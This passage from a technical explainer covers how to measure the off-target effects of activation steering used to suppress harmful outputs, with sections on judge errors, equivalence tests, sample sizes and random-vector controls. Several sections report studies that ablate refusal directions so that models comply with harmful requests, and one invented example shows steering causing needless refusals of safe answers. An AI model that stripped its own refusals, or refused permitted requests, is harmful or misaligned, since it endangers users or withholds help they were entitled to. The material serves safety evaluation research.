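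Bhattacharjee and colleagues used CatQA both to compute vectors and to test them. They were stricter with BeaverTails, computing the vectors from the training portion and taking the test prompts from the test portion. Siu and colleagues split the data for each steered behaviour into three parts, using 40% to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and strength, and 50% for the test. The 10% portion is necessary because a strength chosen on the test prompts would be fitted to them, as would a vector built from them.

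A random split doesn't always keep the training and test prompts separate. BeaverTails has about six answers for each prompt, so a developer who splits it by question–answer pair will put many prompts in both sets. SORRY-Bench has 20 reworded versions of each instruction, which all need to stay in the same set. Xie and colleagues also found that 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 instructions were identical to entries in earlier datasets, so someone who builds a vector from an older dataset should check for duplicates before testing on SORRY-Bench.

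### How a judge creates false cross-effects

Suppose an unsteered model gives 160 hateful outputs, none of them violent, and 40 violent ones. The judge labels each output with its correct category but also labels 10% of the hateful ones as violent, so it counts 40 + 16 = 56 violent outputs. An intervention then suppresses every hateful output and leaves the violent ones unchanged. The judge now counts 40 violent outputs, an apparent fall of 29%.

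More generally,

recorded change in violence = s × (real change in violence) + c × (real change in hate speech)

where s is the share of violent outputs that the judge recognises, and c is the share of purely hateful outputs that it files under violence. In the example, this gives 1 × 0 + 0.1 × (−160) = −16. Every other category that the judge confuses with violence adds a term of the same kind. The false effect grows with the intervention's efficacy, so the interventions that work best on their target produce the largest false cross-effects.

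A developer can use c to subtract the false effect, but c is an estimate. If a human check can only place c between 7% and 13%, the false fall is between 11 and 21 outputs, and the real change in violence could be anything from a fall of 5 to a rise of 5.

Labelling by prompt topic avoids this confusion. The judge decides only whether the model complied, and each answer counts towards the category of its prompt. If the 160 hateful outputs all answered hate speech prompts, they can't affect the violence column. Siu et al. and Xie et al. measure refusal this way. But the method misses harm of an unexpected kind. If a player asks the game character about a robbery and gets a racist rant, the answer will either count as help with robbery or not count as harmful.

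Labelling answers by their content catches cases where a prompt from one category produces harm from another. Llama Guard 2, for example, reads the prompt and the answer and returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a category such as "Violent Crimes". But a judge can confuse categories, so it is best to record both the prompt's category and the output's. If the apparent fall in violence occurs only in answers to hate speech prompts, the judge's labels are the first thing to check.

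The judge should also be able to give an output more than one label. Suppose an answer insults a minority and threatens its members, and a judge that must choose one category picks hate speech. Steering removes the insult but leaves the threat. The judge now picks violence, so violence appears to rise when it has stayed the same. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category prevents this.

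### How often judges are wrong

The 10% in the example is realistic. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) tested a judge model with 8 billion parameters on 3,900 harmful examples, each of which belonged to one category. The judge chose the correct category 76.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse, at 73.3%. The data combine images and text, so the figures may differ for text alone. The smaller judge's accuracy varied widely between categories:

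| Category | Correctly labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial practices | 259 of 293 | 88% |
| Defamation | 88 of 103 | 85% |
| Toxic content | 400 of 476 | 84% |
| Unfair content | 332 of 405 | 82% |
| Security threats | 241 of 294 | 82% |
| Influence operations | 85 of 130 | 65% |
| Trade and compliance | 99 of 160 | 62% |
| False beliefs | 60 of 114 | 53% |

The judge classified 13 of the 114 examples of false beliefs (about 11%) as toxic content. An intervention that suppressed only false beliefs would therefore seem to reduce toxic content too.

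Errors in deciding whether an answer is harmful at all have the opposite effect and hide real changes. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an ensemble of several evaluators, missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Suppose an off-target category really falls from 20 harmful answers in 100 to 14. With those error rates, the judge reports

- before: 20 × 0.836 + 80 × 0.379 = 47.0
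- after: 14 × 0.836 + 86 × 0.379 = 44.3

The judge shrinks every change by the same factor, 1 − 0.164 − 0.379 = 0.457, so the real fall of 6 points is recorded as 2.7 points, which is inside a 3-point margin. These error rates come from answers to jailbreaks, which are harder to judge than answers to plain requests, so the judge should be more accurate in most tests.

Dividing the recorded change by 0.457 gives the correct answer only if the judge makes errors at the same rate before and after steering. The rates may differ because steering can change the style of the text as well as its content. According to the benchmark, errors may also vary between hazards and experimental conditions, so they may not cancel out when systems are compared.

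### Checking the judge

Researchers usually estimate these errors with human labels. Annotators should label a sample from every category, including outputs that the judge marked safe, so that they can find harm it missed. The sample should include both steered and unsteered outputs, and the annotators shouldn't know which are which. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares its automated judge with 600 human-labelled answers. For each harm domain, it calculates the share of harmless answers that the judge flagged and the share of harmful answers that it missed. It gives a confidence interval for each rate, which matters because each domain contains far fewer than 600 answers.

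An overall figure can hide a weak category. Siu and colleagues checked 100 of their refusal outputs and found that people agreed with the judge on 96% of them. They also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would give 50% agreement, then κ = (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92, as they report. This is very good agreement on whether the model complied, but 100 outputs spread over dozens of categories give little evidence about any one category. For subtler behaviours such as sycophancy, they cite earlier work with an average κ of 0.71 and advise treating those results as trends.

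Human annotators disagree too. In BeaverTails, they agreed on whether a pair was safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a substantial share of a judge model's apparent errors came from reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. A developer should therefore have more than one person label each output and look closely at the disagreements. Many will be about where one category ends and another begins, which the written definitions should settle.

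Checking scores with a second judge model costs less than using human annotators. Ong and colleagues scored their outputs with one model and had a model from another family rescore some of them. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both models ranked the outputs in the same order. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still be wrong in the same way, for example by confusing hate speech with violence.

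### Labels for answers that are not harmful

"Harmful" and "not harmful" are too few labels. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment if it contains material that helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology. They count everything else as refusal, so incoherent text counts as refusal too.

A better scheme separates harmful answers, safe answers, refusals, deflections and incoherent text. A deflection avoids the request without openly refusing it, for example by changing the subject or asking for details the model doesn't need. *There Is More to Refusal* found that steering along different refusal directions produced different styles of non-compliance, including explicit refusals, requests for clarification and softer deflections. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss many of these. For incoherent text, Siu and colleagues' judge prompt for sycophancy and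 similar behaviours has a separate field for marking an output as invalid.

The answers also have to be long enough to label. Siu and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per answer, which they list as a limitation. At that length, an answer that begins with 64 tokens of warnings before giving the instructions would look like a refusal.

Separate labels can reveal a side effect that the harm count misses. In this invented example, a developer gives the game character 100 prompts about fraud before and after applying the hate speech intervention:

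| Answer to a fraud prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35 | 34 |
| Safe answer | 40 | 15 |
| Deflection | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal | 20 | 46 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 0 |

The rate of harmful answers to fraud prompts changed by one point, so fraud passes the test in the original matrix. But the character refuses 26 more of every 100 prompts, and nearly all of those refusals replace safe answers that players could have used.

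## Deciding whether another category has changed

In the last example, harmful answers to fraud prompts went from 35 in 100 to 34 with the hate speech intervention. With only 100 prompts, the true change could be much larger. To claim that fraud stayed the same, a developer needs a test designed to show that a change is small, and enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of no change

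The usual statistical test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%. A higher p-value means only that the data give no strong evidence of a change. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one.

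Suppose 6 of the 100 fraud answers went from harmful to harmless under steering, and 5 went the other way. A 6–5 split is as even as 11 changes can be, so the p-value is 1. But the same data are compatible with a true fall of 6 points in the rate of harmful answers, which is twice the 3-point margin in the earlier matrix.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, switched off 250 components of Gemma-2-9B's activations linked to refusing harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 5, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.85, while its compliance with questions about its own system prompt, an off-target category, rose by only 0.05. However, each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the off-target change (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from −0.25 to +0.35. A second intervention,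 designed for the system-prompt questions, raised compliance with them by 0.20. That is within the interval, so the data don't rule out that the first intervention affected these questions more than the second did.

### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer starts by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin, and needs data that contradict this. The most common version is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a 3-point margin, the developer tests separately whether the true change could be a fall of 3 points or more and whether it could be a rise of 3 points or more. If the data reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the change is within the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test on a sample can show that a change is exactly zero.

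Equivalently, the category passes if the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.

Let n be the number of prompts, b the number whose answers became harmful under steering, and c the number whose answers became harmless. Then

change d = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

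90% interval = d ± 1.645 × standard error

For the 100 fraud prompts, d is −0.01 with a standard error of 0.033, so the interval runs from −6.5 to +4.5 percentage points. The table adds two larger invented fraud tests with the same rates of change, and one invented harassment test.

| Test | Became harmful | Became harmless | Change (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 3 points? |
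|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, 100 prompts | 5 | 6 | −1 | −6.5 to +4.5 | No | Undecided |
| Fraud, 2,000 prompts | 100 | 120 | −1 | −2.2 to +0.2 | No | Yes |
| Fraud, 10,000 prompts | 500 | 600 | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment, 100 prompts | 3 | 15 | −12 | −18.7 to −5.3 | Yes | No |

In the third row, fraud fell, but by too little to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing how well models solve puzzles in English and Korean. Paired tests found a difference between the languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all four passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

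A report should call the first row undecided, because it is neither a pass nor a proven side effect. Ong and colleagues reported a result this way when they checked whether a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal. With about 50 vectors per model, they could rule out a moderate positive correlation but could not show that the correlation was close to zero.

An equivalence test checks only the net change, so it can miss changes that cancel out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with compressed versions that need less memory. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different sets of questions right. A developer should therefore report b and c as well as the difference. If all 5 newly harmful fraud answers help with scams on elderly people, that is a problem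 even though the total barely changed.

### Setting the margin

Statistics can't determine how large a change is acceptable. The paper on *baymedr*, a statistics package for medical trials, leaves that decision to experts in the field or to regulators. On a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, for example, researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. Tomek and colleagues cite the rule for comparing two versions of a drug, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio between them to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

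A developer can set a separate margin for each harm category, based on how bad one more harmful answer would be and how many users might receive one. Suppose players send the game character 20,000 prompts about weapons a month. A rise of one percentage point would mean 200 more harmful answers a month. The studio might therefore allow a rise of only 1 point for weapons, but 3 for fraud and 5 for insults.

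The limits for a rise and a fall can also differ, because each is tested separately. A studio might accept a 5-point fall in weapons answers but only a 1-point rise. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, describes dropping one limit, which suits the weaker claim of "no added harm".

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, shows how much a finding of equivalence can depend on the equivalence margin. It compared its experimental conditions in 15 pairs, with 530 results per condition. Only three pairs were equivalent with a 5-point margin, but all 15 were equivalent with a 10-point margin.

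If nobody set a margin in advance, a researcher can still report the smallest margin that the data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but describes the result as a bound on the size of the effect, not as a finding of equivalence. Many claims have no margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality practically unchanged, and none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

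### How many prompts the test needs

In a paired design, the developer runs the same prompts with and without steering. If the true change is zero, the number of prompts required is

n = (1.645 + z)² × D / m²

Here m is the margin and D is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. z depends on the power, which is the chance that the test passes when there is no true change. For 90% power, z is 1.645. With a 5-point margin and 10% of prompts changing label, n = 3.29² × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 433 prompts per category.

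An unpaired design uses different prompts for the steered and unsteered models. In that case, 2p(1 − p) replaces D, where p is the share of harmful answers. If p is 40%, each model needs about 2,080 prompts. This is many more than a paired design needs, because one set of prompts may happen to draw more harmful answers than the other. In a paired design, a prompt that gets a harmful answer from both models adds nothing to the difference.

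Many existing datasets have too few prompts per category to show that a change stays within a 5-point margin. CatQA has 50 questions per category. If 10% of labels change, its paired 90% interval is about ±7.4 points, which would not fit inside the margin even if the observed change were zero. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, which would give about ±16 points.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. With 10% of labels changing, a 3-point margin takes about 1,200 prompts and a 1-point margin about 10,800. A small but real change also makes the test harder to pass. If the true change is 2 points and the margin is 5, 433 prompts give only about 63% power, and 90% power takes about 950. Testing whether two interventions interact usually takes more prompts still, because it compares four conditions instead of two.

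The developer has to estimate D from a pilot run. Singh found that the number of questions needed to compare a model with its compressed version depended on how many answers changed, not on how hard the questions were. The comparison took almost three times as many questions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as on GPQA, a harder science test, because far more answers changed on MMLU.

Singh's published sample sizes should be almost 40% larger. His formula uses a value of z that assumes only one of the two tests can fail, but either can fail when the true change is zero. The published sizes therefore give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%.

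The interval formula fails when labels rarely change, as they may in a category with few harmful answers. If none of 300 prompts changes label, the formula gives an interval of ±0, but about 1% of all such prompts could still change label. An exact method for small counts is better in these cases.

### Repeated sampling

Random sampling changes some labels even without steering. If a model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, two unsteered runs will give different labels for that prompt half the time. Comparing two unsteered runs shows how much of D comes from this noise. If the unsteered model usually fails an equivalence test against itself, the test is too small.

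Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the labels reduces the noise. If all of the 10% comes from random sampling, four answers per prompt would cut the required number of prompts from 433 to about 108. But if steering makes some prompts more likely to get a harmful answer and others less likely, sampling more answers per prompt won't remove that variation.

Repeated answers also don't count as separate prompts, so 20 answers to each of 50 prompts are not 1,000 independent results. The developer should average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the interval from those averages. Ong and colleagues handled their slopes this way, basing each test on 96 prompts rather than the 1,920 answers to them.

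A developer can instead make the model always choose its most probable next token. The output then hardly varies, but the test covers only one of the answers users might see. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used this setting in an equivalence test with 635 paired cases and a 5-point margin. One system passed, while another would have needed a 12-point margin to pass. The paper notes that its intervals leave out variation between generations.

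### Many categories at once

A developer may want to search for side effects or to claim that there are none, and these aims need different statistics.

If you test many categories for a difference, some will look significant by chance. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 cross-effects in Gemma-3-4B. At the 5% level, about 170 would have been significant even if steering had no side effects. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to an average of 5% of the declared changes.

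Suppose the five smallest p-values among ten off-target categories are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, five categories would count as changed. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and counts that category and all those with smaller p-values as changed. Here that p-value is the third, so three categories count as changed.

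Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to declare a change, so fewer categories are found to have changed. The correction can't support a claim of selectivity, because testing more categories would make each one more likely to appear unchanged.

To claim that every off-target category is unchanged, the developer needs each one to pass its own equivalence test. This is called an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If any category has changed by more than the margin, the claim can pass only if that category passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many categories are tested.

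Requiring every test to pass lowers the overall power. If an intervention is perfectly selective and each of ten independent tests has 90% power, all ten will pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Raising that to 90% takes about 710 prompts per category instead of 433.

A selectivity claim can fail because the intervention has side effects or because a category has too few prompts, so the developer should check which categories failed and why. An interval from −6 to +5 means that the category needs more prompts, while one from −19 to −5 shows a side effect.

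### Random directions as a control

A vector may change the model's behaviour because of what its direction represents, or because adding any vector of that length disrupts the model. To tell which, researchers repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. Khindkar and Povarova gave a model questions about the system prompt and added a direction associated with harmful requests to its activations. The rate of words such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same length, it stayed between 1.13 and 2.16.

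Comparing the steering vector with one random vector is not enough, since another might behave differently. Ong and colleagues report that random directions barely moved their scores, but they checked only six cells of the matrix with one random seed. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses at least five random vectors for each test and compares them with the steering vector at every strength. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also uses five, and reports that its results hardly depended on which one it used for comparison.

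A formal test needs many more. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of random vectors with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random vectors)

With 100 random vectors, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used three kinds of control and corrected p for the three comparisons, which would have raised this minimum to about 0.03. Its significance threshold was 0.01, so it used 320 vectors of each kind.

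Vectors of equal length can also disrupt a model by very different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until all of them shifted the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, which had an effect of 4.23 on their score. They compared it with the following controls:

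| Control | 95% of vectors had an effect below | Vectors that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Vectors rebuilt from the same pairs, with the positive and negative examples swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector easily outperformed the fully random directions, but the other two controls came much closer. A developer who used only the random directions would have overestimated how much of the effect was specific to sycophancy. The third control is harder to interpret because the four vectors that outperformed the real one all pointed in nearly the same direction as it, so they may have worked for the same reason.

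Random vectors can help explain why an off-target category changed. If the hate speech vector cuts fraud by 8 points and equally disruptive random vectors cut it by 7, the cause is probably general disruption, but the intervention still isn't selective, because fraud changed. If random vectors don't change fraud, the side effect is specific to the hate speech vector, and a different vector for hate speech might avoid it.

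### Choosing the layer and strength

Developers usually try many combinations of layer and strength. If they choose among them using the test prompts, the result will look better than it really is, and this bias grows as they try more combinations.

Suppose a developer tests 40 settings (eight layers at five strengths each) on 100 harassment prompts. Every setting truly cuts harassment by 6 points and changes 10% of the labels. If the errors are independent, at least one setting has a better than 90% chance of showing a change of no more than one point. The developer would probably pick that setting and report it as selective, although on new prompts harassment would again fall by about 6 points. In a real test the errors would partly overlap because all the settings share the same prompts, but the bias would remain.

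Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, search a grid of layers and strengths and report the best result, which they call the "steering potential". They use it to compare different ways of building a vector, running the same search for each. That is reasonable for a comparison, but the best score probably overstates how well the chosen setting would work on new prompts.

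Keeping the test prompts separate removes this bias, but the chosen setting may fail the test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how often this happens for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect among those that seemed to keep losses on three general ability benchmarks within a set limit, then retested it on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and its losses were reliably within the limit.

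| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Settings that survived the retest |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

The effects on the target behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of data. The off-target limits were much less reliable. Some failures at 1 point were probably due to the size of the test rather than real damage. With about 1,500 questions per benchmark and 5% of answers changing, even a harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit on any one benchmark about half the time. Raj also found that settings within the limits could still damage abilities the three benchmarks did not cover.

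A claim of selectivity has to include the layer of the intervention as well as its strength. In Khindkar and Povarova's study, switching off the components linked to harmful requests had no clear effect on compliance with the system-prompt questions at layer 20, but raised it by 0.65 at layer 31.

Testing a range of strengths shows how close the chosen strength is to one that causes side effects. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe losses of accuracy and coherence, but it tested only one strength and says that lower ones might have avoided the damage. Side effects don't always grow steadily from zero as strength increases. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved off-target scores.

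### Comparing methods at equal efficacy

Stronger steering usually has larger side effects, so comparing two methods at their default strengths can favour the weaker one. In the earlier example, the hate speech vector cut hate speech by 36 points and harassment by 12 at α = 2. Suppose a second method, at its default strength, cuts them by 22 and 4. At α = 1, the vector also cuts hate speech by 22 points but harassment by only 2, so it is more selective than the second method at equal efficacy, even though it looks less selective at α = 2.

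To compare methods at equal efficacy, the developer should use the selection data to measure each method at several strengths and find the strength at which each reaches the same efficacy, such as a 20-point fall in hate speech. The developer then uses the test data to check whether the methods still have equal efficacy and to measure how much each off-target category changes.

It is best to compare the categories one by one, because methods with the same target can have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B against one kind of hallucination. One method also reduced a second kind, while the other made it worse.

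Some researchers do the reverse and compare efficacy at an equal level of quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect among the steering strengths at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both score above 85 out of 100. The comparison depends on that threshold. In the paper's tests of steering towards emotions, two of the stronger methods lost more than 90 points on the measure of effect when the threshold rose from 75 to 90, and another lost 64. One of the weaker methods lost nothing, because its output already met the higher threshold.

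## How far steering effects spread

Two large studies measured the side effects of steering on many behaviours. Developers can use them to estimate roughly how many off-target changes to expect and which to look for first. Both studies cover broad behaviours, such as empathy and sycophancy, more than separate harm categories, and they tested models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to pairs of harms such as hate speech and fraud, or to large commercial models.

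### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues built their cross-effect matrices for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used six sets of 16 prompts to give every behaviour a chance to appear. The sets covered ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and requests that border on harmful.

The researchers collected four answers to every prompt at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. For each cell of the matrix, they fitted a separate line for each of the 96 prompts and averaged the slopes.

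Depending on the model, 33 to 50% of the behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The average vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies more clearly also made it offer more unsolicited suggestions. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this figure comes from the six-cell check mentioned earlier.

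Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9. Nine detectable side effects could still defeat a claim of selectivity, depending on how much change in other behaviours the margins allow.

These counts include only the effects that the test could detect. The matrix shows the remaining 50 to 67% of pairs as zeros, but a larger test would probably find small effects in some of them. Some of the significant pairs are also likely to be false positives, perhaps 56 of the 1,124 in Gemma-3-4B at the 5% false discovery rate that the Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows.

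The overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix twice, once from each half of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. However, all the scores come from a judge model. A human rater checked 15 behaviours and ranked the answers much as the judge did on only four, including empathy and detection of harmful intent.

### Elaborate and terse answers

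A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Many vectors made the models elaborate more, so they took more initiative, gave more examples and background explanation, and wrote fewer short, punchy answers. Others had the opposite effect.

Answer length doesn't fully explain the pattern. It accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the pattern remained after the researchers removed the statistical effect of length from the judge's scores. Overlapping definitions don't explain the pattern either, because in unsteered answers the strongest pattern among the same 67 behaviours accounted for no more than 10% of the variation.

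This could affect a test of harm suppression. If the hate speech vector makes the game character terse, its answers to fraud prompts may leave out the steps that made them useful to a criminal. The judge would then count fewer of them as harmful, and fraud would appear to fall even though the vector had nothing to do with fraud. A developer can check for this by recording how detailed the answers are, including the answers to benign prompts.

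About half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same when the researchers removed the elaboration pattern from the matrix. For four core safety behaviours, including strictness of refusal, the pattern explained 41 to 43% of the squared effects in the Gemma models and 60% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Side effects on safety tests

Siu and colleagues used fewer behaviours but more methods. They tested five ways of steering on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

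| Method | How it finds a direction | How it applies the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of means | Ablates it at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of means | Ablates it at one layer, then restores the average component found in the negative examples |
| CAA | Difference of means, from multiple-choice pairs | Adds it at one layer, only to tokens after the user's instruction |
| PCA | Direction in which the examples' activations vary most | Adds it at one layer |
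| LAT | Direction in which differences between randomly paired examples vary most | Adds a direction at each of several layers |

The benchmark groups 18 datasets into nine "perspectives", or areas of safety. Two cover hallucination, which can mean contradicting a supplied text or making unsupported claims. Another two cover bias, either in stereotyped answers or in agreement with toxic statements about a group. The other five are refusal, social behaviours (such as sycophancy), reasoning, epistemic integrity (honesty and factual accuracy), and normative judgement (moral and political questions).

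Siu and colleagues steered five of these areas and measured the effects on all of them. They tried to reduce both kinds of hallucination and both kinds of bias, but their refusal intervention did the opposite of suppressing harm, because it removed refusals so that the model answered harmful requests. A developer can't predict the side effects of a harm-suppressing intervention by reversing the ones measured here, especially since adding the refusal direction tends to produce blanket refusal. The hallucination and bias results are closer to the developer's case, because those interventions suppress an unwanted kind of output.

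The table gives the entanglement scores averaged over the models. Each score is a root-mean-square change in percentage points. The table leaves out political views, where neither direction of change is better.

| Area measured | Steering to remove refusals | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Normative judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
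| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, and reasoning changed very little. Results on questions about long documents were also fairly stable, changing by at most 6.1 points. The usual benchmarks of general ability therefore seem among the least likely to reveal a side effect, so a developer should test sycophancy and moral judgement first.

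Part of the difference may be noise, because each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, while the two main reasoning tests had 448 and 500. If 10% of labels changed at random, the score on a test with 110 prompts would typically move by about 3 points, and the score on one with 500 by about 1.4. Noise of that size could explain much of the 3.7 and 4.2 in the table, but is unlikely to explain the 12.9.

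Some changes were much larger than the averages. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and commonsense morality by up to 26%. Three of the five methods barely removed refusals. On the prompts used to choose settings, they left Llama-3.1-8B complying with less than 7% of harmful requests, compared with 80% for DIM and 65% for ACE. The first column therefore probably understates the side effects of the two methods that did remove refusals.

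Harmful changes made up 84% of the total entanglement. The main exception was epistemic integrity, which improved more than it worsened when steering removed refusals.

### Differences between models and methods

The same intervention can have different side effects in different models. Removing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B much worse on explicit bias and commonsense morality, but had negligible effects on both in Qwen-2.5-7B. Hallucination steering caused political shifts in opposite directions, of up to 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

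The side effects of steering can't always be predicted from what the behaviours mean. In an additional experiment, Siu and colleagues steered models towards better moral judgement. In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the methods made the model contradict supplied texts less often, but increased the other kind of hallucination and both kinds of bias, even though one might expect a more moral model to be less biased.

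Side effects also depend on the settings. When Siu and colleagues removed their limit on shifts in next-token probabilities, the side effects of steering against refusal and hallucination often more than doubled. Adding a gate reduced them, but not to zero.

The scoring method can also change the result. Under steering, Llama-3.1-8B failed to choose a valid option in about two-thirds of its answers to the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. This measures political leaning better, but users would still see the invalid answers.

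Some patterns held across model sizes. In Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, removing refusals affected social behaviours more than any other behaviours. Results from one model family over such a narrow range of sizes are too limited to show much about systems many times larger. A developer can use the pattern to decide what to test, but still has to test the exact combination of model, method and target.

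### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Comparing steering vectors takes less work than measuring every side effect, but it may miss some of them. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Even if the hate speech and harassment vectors had a similarity near 0, steering to suppress hate speech might still change how much harassment the model produces.

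Cosine similarity between steering vectors can't predict side effects in general, because it is symmetric and side effects can differ by direction. It gives the same prediction for the effect of steering hate speech on harassment as for the effect of steering harassment on hate speech. Ong and colleagues found 39, 95 and 53 pairs of behaviours in their three models where both effects were significant but had opposite signs. Any symmetric measure must get at least one sign wrong in each of these pairs.

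The opposite signs are unlikely to be noise. When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both signs held in both halves for 95 to 100% of the pairs.

Ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out when fitting the prediction, and only about 1% in Gemma-3-12B. The best of several variants reached 23%. The best variant differed between models, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

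Similarity may also fail because it treats every part of a vector as equally important. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on proprietary models that split the vectors for different concepts into two parts. One part consisted of a few directions to which the model's output was especially sensitive, and accounted for about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead. Two steering vectors could therefore look similar because their less influential parts match, yet have different effects. The experiment's report was self-published, and the survey identifies no replication.

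Other simple measurements of a vector have similar problems. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures. They tested whether vectors worked better when their positive and negative examples were further apart, and found almost no correlation (−0.045). This result is about how well vectors work, not their side effects, but it is another reason to test a vector by steering with it.

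### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that can differ between the two directions. It uses one vector to represent the behaviour being steered and a different one to recognise the behaviour that might change. The method has four steps:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model, with a judge's scores for every behaviour. Record the activations at the layer where steering will take place and at another layer four or five further on.
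2. For each behaviour, fit a probe, which is a linear formula that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one.
4. Pass the steering vector through the map and take its dot product with each probe.

If v is the steering vector, W is the map and r is the probe, then

forecast = (Wv)·r

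A positive result means that steering should increase the behaviour, and a negative one that it should reduce it.

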